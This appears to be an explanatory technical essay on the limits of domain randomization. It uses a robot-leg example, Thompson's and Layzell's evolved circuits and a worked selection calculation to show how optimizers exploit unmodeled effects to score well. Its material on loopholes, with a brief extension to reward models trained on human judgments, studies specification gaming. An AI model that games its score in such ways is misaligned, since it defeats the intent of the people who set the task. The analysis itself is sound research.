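# Why randomizing modeled parameters cannot close loopholes in unmodeled physics

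## Models, parameters and what randomization varies

Engineers can use a computer program to search for the design of a walking robot or a small electronic circuit. The program proposes candidates, tests them and builds new candidates from those that did well. Millions of tests on real hardware would be slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so most testing happens in a simulator, a program that computes how a physical system would behave. No simulator matches the world exactly, and roboticists call the mismatch the reality gap.

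Domain randomization is one of the most common ways to prepare a design for the gap between simulation and the real world. Engineers train across many versions of a simulator, drawing quantities such as masses, friction coefficients and delays at random from chosen ranges. They hope that a design that works in all these versions will also work in the real world. However, the method can vary only the quantities the simulator contains. How much this limit matters is less clear, and asking the question precisely requires some notation.

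### How a score selects a design

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of coded designs. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* describes a version in which an evaluation function scores each design on its task, and designs with better scores leave more offspring, which inherit their parents' code with some mutation and mixing. Reinforcement learning usually improves a single design, called a policy, which is a rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Most policies are now neural networks. Each step of a trial yields a numerical reward, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the trial, with later ones counting for less.

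The engineer's intentions affect the search only through the scoring formula and the test conditions. Suppose she wants a leg that walks far without wearing out its gearbox, but scores only distance. A gait that hammers the gears will then score higher than a smooth one if it goes even slightly farther. A loophole is a way to score well that the designers did not intend and that their specification or model does not exclude.

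Simulators offer many loopholes. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) warn in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that a learner can exploit the simulator and fit to features that do not occur in the world. They cite agents in a simulated game that gained an unexpected advantage from the physics engine, the part of the program that computes motion and contact. A robot policy that relies on such an exploit scores well in training but fails on the real machine.

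### The simulator and the world as functions

A simulator takes the current state of a system (say, the angles and speeds of a robot's joints) and an action (the motor commands) and computes the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t; \xi)$$

The symbol $\xi$ stands for the list of modeled parameters, which are the quantities that the simulator represents and that can take different values. Mass, friction and delay are typical entries. Write $\theta$ for the adjustable numbers of the design itself, such as the weights of its network, and $J(\theta, \xi)$ for its expected return in the simulator with parameters $\xi$. Ordinary training fixes $\xi$ and looks for the $\theta$ with the highest return. Domain randomization draws $\xi$ from a probability distribution $p(\xi)$ and maximizes the average:

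$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right]$$

The program usually draws a new $\xi$ at the start of each trial and holds it until the trial ends. The engineers choose $p(\xi)$. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) had to set between 31 and 67 parameters, depending on the task, and began with educated guesses that they corrected by trial and error. Wider ranges cover larger errors in the model, but *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent application to vehicle drivetrains, lists two drawbacks, a harder learning problem and potentially more cautious policies. Because the objective is an average over $\xi$, a policy can do badly on a rare draw and still have the best score.

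The world needs one more symbol:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t; \xi, z)$$

Here $z$ is everything that affects the outcome but has no variable in the simulator. The simulator computes the special case in which $z$ is absent. An unmodeled effect is a physical influence in $z$, which no setting of $\xi$ produces. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) gives two everyday examples: motors that respond differently after warming up, and soft robot feet that most simulators treat as rigid.

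An effect can belong to $z$ even if engineers know about it. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that simulators rarely model batteries, because a battery's voltage depends on load, temperature, age and history in ways that are awkward to compute. Roboticists know that the voltage sags, but they usually leave this out of the simulation. Unknown unknowns, factors that designers neither represent nor know they have left out, are harder to deal with because nobody can decide to add them.

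### A robot leg with a cable

Suppose a leg's knee motor sits in the hip and pulls the shin through a cable. The simulator models the leg's mass and the friction in the knee joint, so both are in $\xi$. It treats the cable as ideal and assumes that all of the motor's pull reaches the knee. A real cable loses some of the pull to friction where it bends around its guides, and this loss is the leg's $z$. The textbook rule for a sliding cable is that a bend of angle $\varphi$ passes on a fraction $e^{-\mu\varphi}$ of the pull, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between cable and guide. With $\mu = 0.2$, the knee gets 90% of the pull when the leg is nearly straight and the cable bends by 30 degrees, but only 66% in a deep crouch that bends the cable by 120 degrees.

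Randomizing $\xi$ changes how heavy the leg is and how stiff the knee is from trial to trial. A controller that scores well on average must tolerate all of these variations, so it will probably keep some torque in reserve and correct its movements as it goes. Both also help with the real cable, where the reserve may cover a modest loss.

No trial, however, includes the loss of cable pull that comes with crouching. If the fastest gait in the simulator crouches deeply and pushes off hard, it gets full torque under every draw of mass and friction, at an angle where the real cable delivers two thirds. Wider ranges do not change this, because ordinary joint friction grows with the speed of the joint, while the cable loses a fraction of the motor's pull that grows as the crouch deepens. A high friction value can match the loss at one speed and posture but will be wrong at others.

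*Residual Physics Learning and System Identification for Sim-to-real Transfer of Policies* (2023) describes a buoyancy-assisted legged robot whose cable-driven joints were a main source of the reality gap. Its simulator assumed an ideal relation between motor command and knee angle, but the hardware deviated from this because of friction, torque limits and unmodeled cable dynamics. The team first tried to reduce the mismatch by tuning eight parameters, including spring constants and motor gains, until simulated joint angles matched recorded ones, in effect using modeled parameters to compensate for physics the simulator lacked.

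The other remedy is to add the variable to the model. *MuJoCable* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends the physics engine MuJoCo with a model of cables that bend over moving surfaces, go slack and rub. On a simulated 18-joint tendon-driven robot, the extension showed loads building up through friction, which MuJoCo's own tendon model does not represent. Once the effect is in the simulator, its friction coefficient is another entry in $\xi$ that engineers can randomize. Which variables belong to $\xi$ and which to $z$ therefore depends on the model and changes when the model improves.

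### Wrong values, missing variables and artifacts

Changing a simulator's parameters can correct a wrong mass, but it cannot add cable friction that the simulator doesn't model. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested a case where only the parameter values were wrong. In place of a real robot, they used a second simulated pendulum with the same equations but a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, where the training simulator assumed 1.0 for both. Estimating the two values from ten recorded trials on the target raised the average return from −771 to −344 (closer to zero is better). Randomizing both values between 0.3 and 3.0, a range that includes the true ones, gave −749 without any measurement.

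So even where the truth lies inside $p(\xi)$, randomization can be a poor substitute for measuring. Rizvi and Tomar attribute this to one policy for the whole range being mediocre on any particular pendulum, though they concede that the wide range may also have needed longer training. They do not extend the result to missing variables. Fitting mass and length cannot remove errors from unmodeled friction, backlash and contact, and they expect broad randomization to help more with those errors than it did in their test. If they are right, varying $\xi$ gives some protection against $z$, but their experiment had no $z$ and so could not test this.

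Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, express the distinction mathematically. They rearrange the equations of motion so that every change in $\xi$ appears as an extra torque on the joints, a function $\tau(s; \xi)$ of the robot's state. The possible values of $\xi$ give a set of such functions. The real robot also differs from the unmodified simulator by some torque function, and Cha and colleagues state that successful transfer requires this function to lie in the set. It falls outside the set because simulators do not let engineers change every parameter during training, and because their equations cannot represent effects such as hysteresis in the gears.

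They then tested policies for a humanoid robot in simulation, with a commanded speed of 0.8 meters per second. Policies trained with domain randomization averaged 0.42 under normal conditions and 0.17 with joint damping and friction at the top of their ranges. When springs, which were absent from training, were added at the joints, the policies from two of three training runs collapsed and the third did not advance. This fits the theory, but the springs were also strong, each exerting about 50 newton-meters at eleven degrees from rest, so the size of the disturbance may explain as much as its novelty. "Requires" is also too strong, because policies trained the same way walked on the physical robot in the laboratory, whose gears surely have effects that the simulator's equations cannot express.

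The reverse error is a simulator artifact, which is behavior present in the simulator but absent from the world. Simulators advance time in discrete steps and approximate contact to reduce computation. Aljalbout and colleagues list the results, such as spurious internal forces and unrealistic motion. A policy can come to depend on an artifact just as it can on a real effect. If every trial uses the same engine, randomizing masses and frictions may leave the artifact unchanged, but changing the engine might alter it. Muratore and colleagues report notable differences between two engines when a policy trained in one ran in the other, and they name numerical solvers and contact models among the usual causes.

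### Noise injection

Engineers can also leave $\xi$ unchanged and use noise injection, which adds random disturbances to sensors, actions, forces or states during training or evaluation. Valassakis and colleagues studied a form in which the simulator keeps one set of parameters and adds a new random force to each degree of freedom at every time step. They had to set only 7 to 13 ranges instead of dozens.

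Many authors count noise as part of domain randomization, but it affects the leg differently from randomized parameters. A randomized mass stays fixed for a whole trial, so a controller with some memory can work out from the leg's response that the leg is heavy, and adapt. A random force averages to zero and has no pattern to work out, but it pushes the leg into states that no setting of $\xi$ would have led to, including some that cable friction would have caused. Valassakis and colleagues use random forces for this purpose, intending the simulation to visit a range of states wide enough to include the real ones. The force can help without resembling the missing effect, and on their real robot arm it did at least as well as randomizing the parameters.

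### Evolution in simulation and on hardware

So far the optimizer has worked in a simulator. When an evolutionary search designs circuits this way, Thompson and colleagues call it extrinsic evolution. In intrinsic evolution, a term they credit to Hugo de Garis, every candidate circuit runs on physical hardware, and its score depends on how that hardware behaves.

What a circuit can exploit depends on whether it evolves extrinsically or intrinsically. Human designers of digital circuits treat a transistor as a switch that is on or off, and they add clocks and other safeguards so that its behavior in between never affects the result. Intrinsic evolution doesn't need this model, so Thompson and colleagues recommend dropping the safeguards. The score then also depends on $z$. An extrinsically evolved circuit can rely only on what the simulator contains, including its artifacts, and on the absence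 of everything else, while an intrinsically evolved circuit can use an unmodeled effect to work, as some of Thompson's own circuits later did. Engineers can still vary the conditions they have thought of, such as temperature or supply voltage, while an intrinsic circuit evolves. Those conditions then play the role of $\xi$, but anything else peculiar to that chip stays the same from test to test.

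### The claim

Recent surveys describe the limit similarly. *World Models* (2026) observes that domain randomization varies parameters inside a fixed physics engine whose structural assumptions may not match reality. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, write that neither a narrow nor a broad $p(\xi)$ covers unmodeled contact or execution effects. *CLASH* (2026), a method for simulating collisions, assumes that tuning a fixed set of physical parameters cannot capture such effects, so it adds a learned correction. Aljalbout and colleagues are more favorable, crediting domain randomization with reducing all kinds of reality gaps and noting that transfer can succeed without an exact copy of the world if the policy is robust to the difference.

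The strong form of the claim is that randomizing $\xi$ cannot remove a design's reliance on an unmodeled effect, or on that effect's absence. Randomization exposes the design only to differences that some setting of $\xi$ can produce, and $z$ does not vary in any of the tests that determine the score.

Whether this limit holds depends partly on how closely the missing effect resembles something in $\xi$, and on whether a controller's caution about known variation extends to variation nobody modeled. Alternatives such as noise, or a guarantee against every disturbance below a certain size, might escape the limit by covering an effect without modeling it. Testing on many physical devices would vary $z$ directly, if the devices differ in the relevant way. The same doubt arises outside physics when the score comes from a network trained on human judgments, because every available version of that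 network may share the same mistake.

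## Evolved circuits that used effects no model contained

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described a circuit that an evolutionary algorithm had configured on a real chip. The circuit worked almost perfectly, but he could not say exactly how, and later attempts to simulate it failed. Over the next few years Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, evolved transistor circuits that depended on a laboratory oscilloscope and, apparently, on radio waves from nearby computers.

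Both men used intrinsic evolution, so their experiments do not test domain randomization directly. But they show what a search can rely on when an effect is present in every trial. They also provide some accidental evidence about variation, because some conditions, such as the order of the tests, changed from trial to trial while others stayed fixed.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). A computer can change an FPGA's circuit by writing new data into the chip's memory. The XC6216 has a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each of which can compute a simple logical function of the signals from its four neighbors and also pass signals straight across. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner with one fixed input and one fixed output. He coded each circuit as a string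 of 1,800 bits. Each cell had 18 bits, which set its function and what it sent to each neighbor.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the input with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided none of these. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the two waves repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, so the circuit had to measure intervals far longer than its cells' response times. Thompson reports that many people thought this would be impossible.

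The algorithm began with 50 random strings. In each generation it kept the best one unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutated bits per string. To test a circuit, the computer loaded it onto the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in a freshly shuffled order. An analog integrator summed the output voltage over each burst. If $i_t$ is the integrator's reading for burst $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts, the score was:

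$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

A circuit scores well if its average output differs strongly between the two tones, and because the score uses an absolute value, either tone can get the high output. The constants $k_1 = 1/30730.746$ and $k_2 = 1/30527.973$ give the two tones slightly different weights. When Thompson weighted them equally, slight frequency effects in the integrator gave a positive score to circuits that merely connected the input to the output, and the search got stuck on them. He adjusted the constants until such circuits scored zero. He could close this loophole in the measuring equipment because he had noticed it.

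Shuffling the tones prevented another loophole. With a fixed order, Thompson's search could in principle have rewarded circuits that followed the order instead of the frequency. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a similar case, in which simulated agents were supposed to learn which objects were edible. The program always alternated food and poison, and the best networks ignored the objects and reversed their behavior each time. Randomizing the order of the objects solved the problem.

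The best of the 50 random circuits put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 220 the best circuit was mostly copying its input, and by generation 1,400 its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would have looked absurd to a digital designer. A logic gate is a small group of transistors whose very high amplification normally drives its output fully high or fully low. He inferred that the evolved circuit also used the continuous range of voltages in between.

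The behavior looked right on the oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson continued to generation 5,000 but saw no further change. The run took two to three weeks.

### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson then worked out which of the 100 cells mattered. He first removed every cell without a chain of connections to the output, which left about half of them. Next, a program picked cells at random, forced each to a constant value and kept it there if the score did not drop. This test missed some cells because their individual effects were so small, although holding several of them constant at once visibly harmed performance. Thompson therefore finished by watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

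Thompson ended up with 32 working cells. A few of them had no connected path through which they could influence the output, yet fixing their values made the circuit worse. Fixing the ones in the top left corner caused only occasional unwanted pulses or a short delay in switching. Another, at the bottom right, was much more important, even though no other cell used the result it computed. Two working connections did run through that cell. Thompson suggested that these cells might affect their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

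### Temperature and position

During evolution the chip's case stayed within about 5 degrees of 31.2°C, and over that range the final circuit worked perfectly. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and the output for the 10 kHz tone began dropping briefly to 0 volts. When he opened the laboratory windows and cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. This did not surprise him, because the circuit's only time reference was its own components, whose resistance, capacitance and delays all change with temperature.

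He also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The score of the previously best circuit fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the original corner, its best circuit also lost some fitness, but another member worked perfectly.

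These results fit the idea that a search produces tolerance to whatever varies during testing and may produce dependence on whatever does not. The circuit tolerated the range of about 10 degrees over which the temperature had drifted, but it performed worse when moved from the position it had always occupied. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the circuit would have tolerated some drift even if the laboratory had stayed at exactly 31.2°C throughout. At the normal temperature, its output was steady at 5 volts for every frequency above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for every frequency below 1.6 kHz. Temperature shifts these limits, but they were far from the test tones. The loss from moving the circuit was 7%, which also suggests that it depended fairly mildly on the particular patch of silicon.

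Later accounts often overstate how much performance the circuit lost when it was moved. Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, writes that the circuit "failed to work" on another chip or on another area of the same chip. Thompson's own figures contradict this for the move within the chip, and he and Layzell later reported worse performance, rather than failure, on other chips of the same type. Thompson went on to evolve circuits on several chips at once, at different temperatures, to make the circuits less dependent on any one chip.

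### The 1999 analysis

Thompson and Layzell published a much closer study of the tone discriminator in 1999. They started by treating the working cells as ordinary logic gates and drawing the resulting logic diagram, which they divided into parts A, B and C. The diagram had several feedback loops, which digital designers allow only when a clock or some other coordination controls them.

Whenever the input goes high, the logic blocks every loop in parts A and B, and both settle into fixed values within 20 nanoseconds. Part C, which contains the loop that holds the output, doesn't change during this time either. The output switches only after the input falls, and within 200 nanoseconds of the fall it has the correct value for that pulse's length.

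The high half of the 1 kHz wave lasts 500 microseconds, and the high half of the 10 kHz wave lasts 50. After the first few nanoseconds of each pulse, the circuit is static until the pulse ends, yet it then responds differently depending on how long the pulse lasted. Something must store the duration even though no gate is switching.

Thompson and Layzell checked this in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They brought internal signals out to the pins one at a time, including at least one from every feedback loop, and saw no activity. They also built a detector from two of the chip's cells to catch any very short pulses circulating unseen, and it found none in any loop.

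They then simulated the circuit in PSPICE, a standard circuit simulator. They tried a wide range of time delays and parasitic capacitances (the unintended capacity of wires and transistors to hold charge), but the simulated circuit never reproduced the successful behavior. A physical copy built from separate chips, with the same kind of gates as the FPGA and similar relative delays, didn't work either.

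In the earlier notation, the delays and capacitances belonged to $\xi$, and whatever stored the pulse length belonged to $z$. The result comes close to demonstrating directly that changing modeled parameters does not produce a missing effect, but Thompson and Layzell could try only some of the possible values and used a digital simulation. A model that followed the voltages inside the FPGA's transistors in more detail might have contained the effect. A search inside their simulation would have rejected this circuit, because it failed there under every setting they tried.

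### What they explained and what they guessed

Thompson and Layzell made some progress in understanding the circuit by studying its first ancestor whose output depended on the input frequency. After each pulse, that ancestor's output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate, yet the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had changed only details such as the source of a signal that a cell did not use.

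The final circuit works in a related way. When a pulse ends, part A begins to oscillate from a state that depends on the pulse's length. Parts B and C convert the resulting difference in the first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation into a steady output. This works only if the signals from A reach B and C with the right delays.

That explains the unconnected cells. They all lie on or beside the paths of these signals, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells on the chip. So a modeled parameter can imitate the circuit's most famous feature. An engineer who randomized delays in a simulator would at least have tested the sensitivity to delays that made those cells matter.

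The starting state of part A remained unexplained. Thompson and Layzell ruled out hidden circuit activity, heating of the chip by its own current, and metastability, in which a gate temporarily stays between its two states. They guessed that some unknown parasitic capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but were not yet sure.

Popular versions of the story tend to lose this distinction. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the search produced a circuit that used "some type of subtle electromagnetic coupling". Thompson mentioned coupling in 1996 as one possible explanation for the unconnected cells' influence, but neither that study nor the later analysis established it. The later analysis traced the influence to delays and suggested stored charge as the source of the timing.

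If the guess about stored charge is right, the missing effect was also less exotic than the story suggests, because circuit simulators can represent capacitors. This capacitor would have been difficult to model because nobody knew where on the chip it was, how large it was or what it was connected to.

Xilinx discontinued this family of chips soon after, and later manufacturers kept their configuration data formats secret, which made the experiment hard to repeat. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) revived the method on a modern Lattice chip whose format other engineers had worked out. The three researchers were still trying to recreate the tone discriminator when they wrote the paper, so what is known about its mechanism comes from a single evolved circuit.

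They evolved an oscillator that depended on its chip much more than Thompson's circuit had. When they copied it to three other chips of the same model, it produced no measurable output on two and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to zero, and normal behavior returned when the chip cooled.

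The chips were similar. A simple hand-designed oscillator ran at 9.365 to 9.912 MHz on four of them, a spread of about 6%. However, the evolved oscillator was unsteady even on its own chip, where its frequency could be off by as much as 100 Hz. The score only counted pulses over one second, so it did not depend on how evenly they were spaced. Some of the fragility may therefore reflect a poor solution that a stricter score would have eliminated.

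### The oscilloscope that completed a circuit

Measuring equipment can't reach most of the inside of an FPGA, so Layzell built an "evolvable motherboard", a board with about 1,500 electronic switches that connect plug-in parts such as transistors. The evolutionary algorithm selects which switches to close, and the experimenter can measure the voltage at any point.

One of his first tasks for it was a NOT gate, whose output should be the opposite of its input, low for high and high for low. Each candidate received 50 high and 50 low inputs in random order. Layzell measured the output five times for each input, with random delays between measurements. After about 2,500 generations, one run produced a gate with a nearly perfect score.

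The gate did not use the 0-volt line, though it should not have worked without it. Layzell found that the gate reached 0 volts through the oscilloscope he was using to watch its output, and that the gate stopped working when he unplugged the instrument. An oscilloscope lets a tiny current through its input, in this case through a resistance of 10 million ohms, and this was enough to complete the circuit.

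Layzell had randomized the order of the inputs and the timing of the measurements, and the gate still worked. But the oscilloscope was connected in every trial, so more randomization of the same kind would not have exposed the gate's dependence on it. A single trial with the oscilloscope disconnected would have exposed that dependence.

It would have been hard to predict which features of the setup the gate needed. Layzell also swapped the board of transistors for other boards, which might easily have disrupted an evolved circuit, but the scores hardly changed.

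### The evolved radio

A later experiment on the same board produced the best-known example of an unlisted influence. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator using ten transistors and no capacitors. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a resistor and a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to build into a chip.

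The trouble was getting started. A network of transistors oscillates only under precise conditions, which random circuits almost never meet, and preliminary runs that rewarded only genuine oscillation got nowhere. Layzell therefore decided to reward a strong output of any kind, including noise, so that the search would have something to improve. The score was:

$$\text{fitness} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr) & \text{if } f > 60\text{ Hz}\\[2ex] a & \text{if } f \le 60\text{ Hz} \end{cases}$$

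Here $a$ is the amplitude of the output and $f$ is its frequency. Both are averages over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart, so each measurement covered only 2 milliseconds. The expression in parentheses is largest when $f$ equals the target of 25 kHz and falls by one for every hertz of error in either direction. The fraction $f_{\min}/f_{\max}$ is the lowest of the 20 frequency readings divided by the highest. It equals 1 for a steady signal and shrinks as the frequency varies more.

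The constant $k$ comes from a converter that turned frequency into voltage, with 25 kHz corresponding to 3 volts. On the second term, a perfectly steady signal at the 25 kHz target therefore scores 3, and a steady signal at 20 kHz scores 2.4. A signal that averages 25 kHz but has readings from 20 to 30 kHz scores 2.

The frequency term disappears below 60 Hz because Layzell had anticipated one signal from the surroundings and excluded it. British mains electricity alternates at 50 Hz and can leak into nearby circuits as hum, which he did not want the converter to register as oscillation.

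Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, producing oscillations within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating properly. On the oscilloscope, their outputs were only 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and that the signals were steady enough during the 2 milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score.

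To pick up radio, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks printed on the motherboard served as the aerial and led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. Bird and Layzell confirmed the high resistance from the behavior of many of the circuits that did not oscillate, whose output voltage rose when someone's hand came near and fell again if the person was electrically grounded. This is good evidence that the input was very sensitive, but weaker evidence of where the signals came from. Bird and Layzell present the radio reception as fact in their abstract, but in their detailed account they write more cautiously that it "seems" some circuits had amplified radio signals.

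This happened because the score rewarded amplitude whatever its source, which steered the search toward amplifiers, and because the room contained a signal that nobody had thought to list. The frequency term also rewarded a steady frequency without checking whether the circuit had generated it. If $a$ was also in volts, 50 millivolts added only 0.05 to the score, so most of a radio circuit's high score must have come from the frequency term.

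Randomizing the transistors' properties would have left the computers transmitting in every trial. But Layzell could have excluded these circuits without knowing anything about radio. He already required 100 millivolts to call a run successful, and none of the radio signals reached that level. Including that threshold in the score would have stopped rewarding these circuits, at least until the search found a stronger amplifier. Longer sampling might also have helped, because it would have caught more of the fluctuation.

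Some of the successful oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering. Bird and Layzell suspected tiny disturbances in the supply voltage. But when they reloaded the circuit onto the board, it ran whether the iron was on or off.

The circuit oscillated only when the computer set the switches in the original order, perhaps because that sequence left a charge somewhere in the circuit. The software controlled the order, so Layzell could easily have varied it from trial to trial if he had suspected that it mattered.

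The researchers never determined how the oscillators kept time. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%. A simulation that included all the parasitic capacitance they expected to find did not oscillate. They thought the motherboard's switches were almost certainly involved, but they could measure only the switches' terminals, not the circuitry inside.

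### Could a simulation have contained these effects?

Bird and Layzell use the radio to argue that evolution in simulation cannot, in practice, produce a new kind of sensor. A simulation's programmer has to specify how each outside influence changes the state of each sensor. Including every influence would take far too much computation, so programmers include only the ones they consider relevant. The search can find new uses for the interactions in the program, but it can't add new interactions. In the motherboard experiments, radio waves were already present in the room, so nobody had to specify them.

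Their other example is a device that the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Iron threads grew between electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulfate solution and received more current when the device behaved as its user wanted. Pask trained one such device to distinguish tones of 50 and 100 Hz in about half a day, although none of its parts had been made to detect sound.

Bird, Layzell and colleagues, in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), compare the interactions in a simulation to the letters of an alphabet. A simulated search can combine these interactions in new ways, as letters combine into new words, but only a physical device can add new kinds of interaction.

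A program can, however, contain interactions its author never noticed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures in the 1990s. Numerical errors in his program could build up when a body part moved very fast, and some creatures gained impossible speed by twitching small parts of their bodies. A simulated search is therefore limited to what the program computes, which may be more than the programmer intended. But these unintended effects do not replace real-world physics missing from the simulation, since a numerical error will not supply a missing radio signal.

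Bird and Layzell's argument is also about discovering an effect, and an effect can be easy to represent once someone has found it. After Layzell worked out what the oscilloscope was doing, a simulation in SPICE, the program family that includes PSPICE, represented the oscilloscope as a resistance, and the simulated circuit worked. Resistors are among the simplest things SPICE can model, but this one had been missing because nobody had thought of the measuring instrument as part of the circuit. Once the resistance is in the model, an engineer can vary it, as with the cable friction in the robot leg. Leaving it out of some trials would lower the score of any circuit that needs it.

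Electronics engineers already design for known variation. According to Layzell, most simulations set the current gain of the BC109, a common transistor, to 350, but real samples range from 200 to 800. An amplifier designed for the gain of one particular BC109 needs only two external resistors but fails with a different BC109. A design that works for any gain above a certain minimum needs about four times as many external components. Evolved circuits could also have to tolerate this variation if the simulator drew the gain from the real range.

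A simulator can include the tone discriminator's delays and vary them over a range, but it cannot include the stored pulse length until someone identifies what on the chip stores it.

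## The argument, premise by premise

The claim that randomizing $\xi$ cannot close loopholes in unmodeled physics rests on four premises:

1. Randomization draws values only for variables in the model.
2. An unmodeled effect is therefore the same in every draw.
3. Selection across draws puts no pressure on reliance on something that never varies.
4. Where a search tests candidates in the presence of the effect, some of them will profit from it.

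If all four premises hold, a search will tend to produce designs that depend on unmodeled effects, and more randomization won't eliminate those designs. The evolved circuits seem to support this strongly, but they ran on real hardware, while most domain randomization happens in simulators. Each premise also has exceptions, even where it applies.

### What counts as a variable in the model

The first premise is close to a definition, since a program can draw values only for quantities it contains. These quantities include more than physical constants. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists sensor bias, observation latency and external disturbances alongside mass and friction. An engineer can add a random push without knowing what might push the robot. She can also randomize the time step, the contact solver or the whole physics engine, and these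 choices then become entries in $\xi$.

Randomizing a simulator's parameters does not account for unmodeled physics in the way that random assignment in a medical trial accounts for unknown factors. Random assignment tends to spread patients' unlisted differences evenly between the treatment and control groups, which works because real patients have those differences even when nobody has listed them. Drawing a random friction coefficient in a simulator changes only the friction and adds none of the physics that the simulator leaves out.

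The same control text recommends evaluating policies on parameter settings held out from training. This catches a policy that overfits to particular draws, but it cannot catch a dependence on $z$ because the held-out draws come from the same simulator.

### Effects that resemble a parameter

An unmodeled effect is absent from every draw in a simulator, so the second premise is literally true there. But a controller responds only to an effect's consequences, and some setting of $\xi$ may produce the same consequences.

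An example from Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, can illustrate this. A single quantity $x$ evolves as

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t + w_t$$

where $u_t$ is the controller's push, $w_t$ is random noise and the true value of $a$ is 1.05. Without control, $x$ grows by 5% per step. The controller pushes back with $u_t = k\,x_t$, so $x$ settles down only if $a + k$ lies between −1 and 1. An engineer who estimates $a$ as 1.01 and trusts the estimate arrives at $k = -0.0424$. On the real system, $a + k$ is then 1.0076, and $x$ keeps growing.

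In the original example, the error of 0.04 comes from a poor estimate, but an unmodeled effect that adds 4% of $x$ at each step would create the same control problem. If the engineer randomizes $a$ over a range that extends past 1.05, any controller that fails to stabilize part of the range has an infinite average cost. Training must therefore produce a controller that also works at 1.05, so randomization fully covers the unmodeled effect.

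The match is exact because the effect and $a\,x_t$ are both proportional to $x$. The robot leg's cable friction has no exact match in the simulator, so randomizing joint friction covers it only partly.

On real hardware, the second premise can also fail because unmodeled effects can vary. Rooms warm up during the day, and people switch equipment on and off. Layzell's oscilloscope was the same in every trial only because he happened to leave it connected.

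### A worked example of selection

The third premise is easiest to test with numbers. Suppose a search compares two designs. The first does the task as intended and scores between 0.65 and 0.85, depending on the draw of $\xi$, with a mean of 0.75. The second does the task less well and scores only 0.60 for it, but gains another 0.35 by exploiting an unmodeled physical coupling. The coupling is present in every trial, so the second design scores 0.95 in every draw.

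The exploiting design scores 0.20 higher on average, and its worst-case score is also higher, at 0.95 against 0.65. Widening the ranges of $\xi$ does not change its score, because neither part of that score depends on $\xi$.

Now let the coupling be absent in a fraction $q$ of trials. The exploiting design then averages $0.60 + 0.35(1-q)$, and the honest design wins if

$$0.60 + 0.35(1 - q) < 0.75, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > \frac{4}{7} \approx 0.57$$

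So the coupling has to be missing from more than half of the trials before the honest design has the higher mean score. In general, this threshold is $1 - (h - t)/b$, where $h$ is the honest design's mean score, $t$ is what the exploiting design earns from the task and $b$ is the bonus from the coupling. The larger the bonus, the closer the threshold is to 1. Occasional trials without the coupling therefore do little to offset a large bonus if the search compares designs only by their mean scores.

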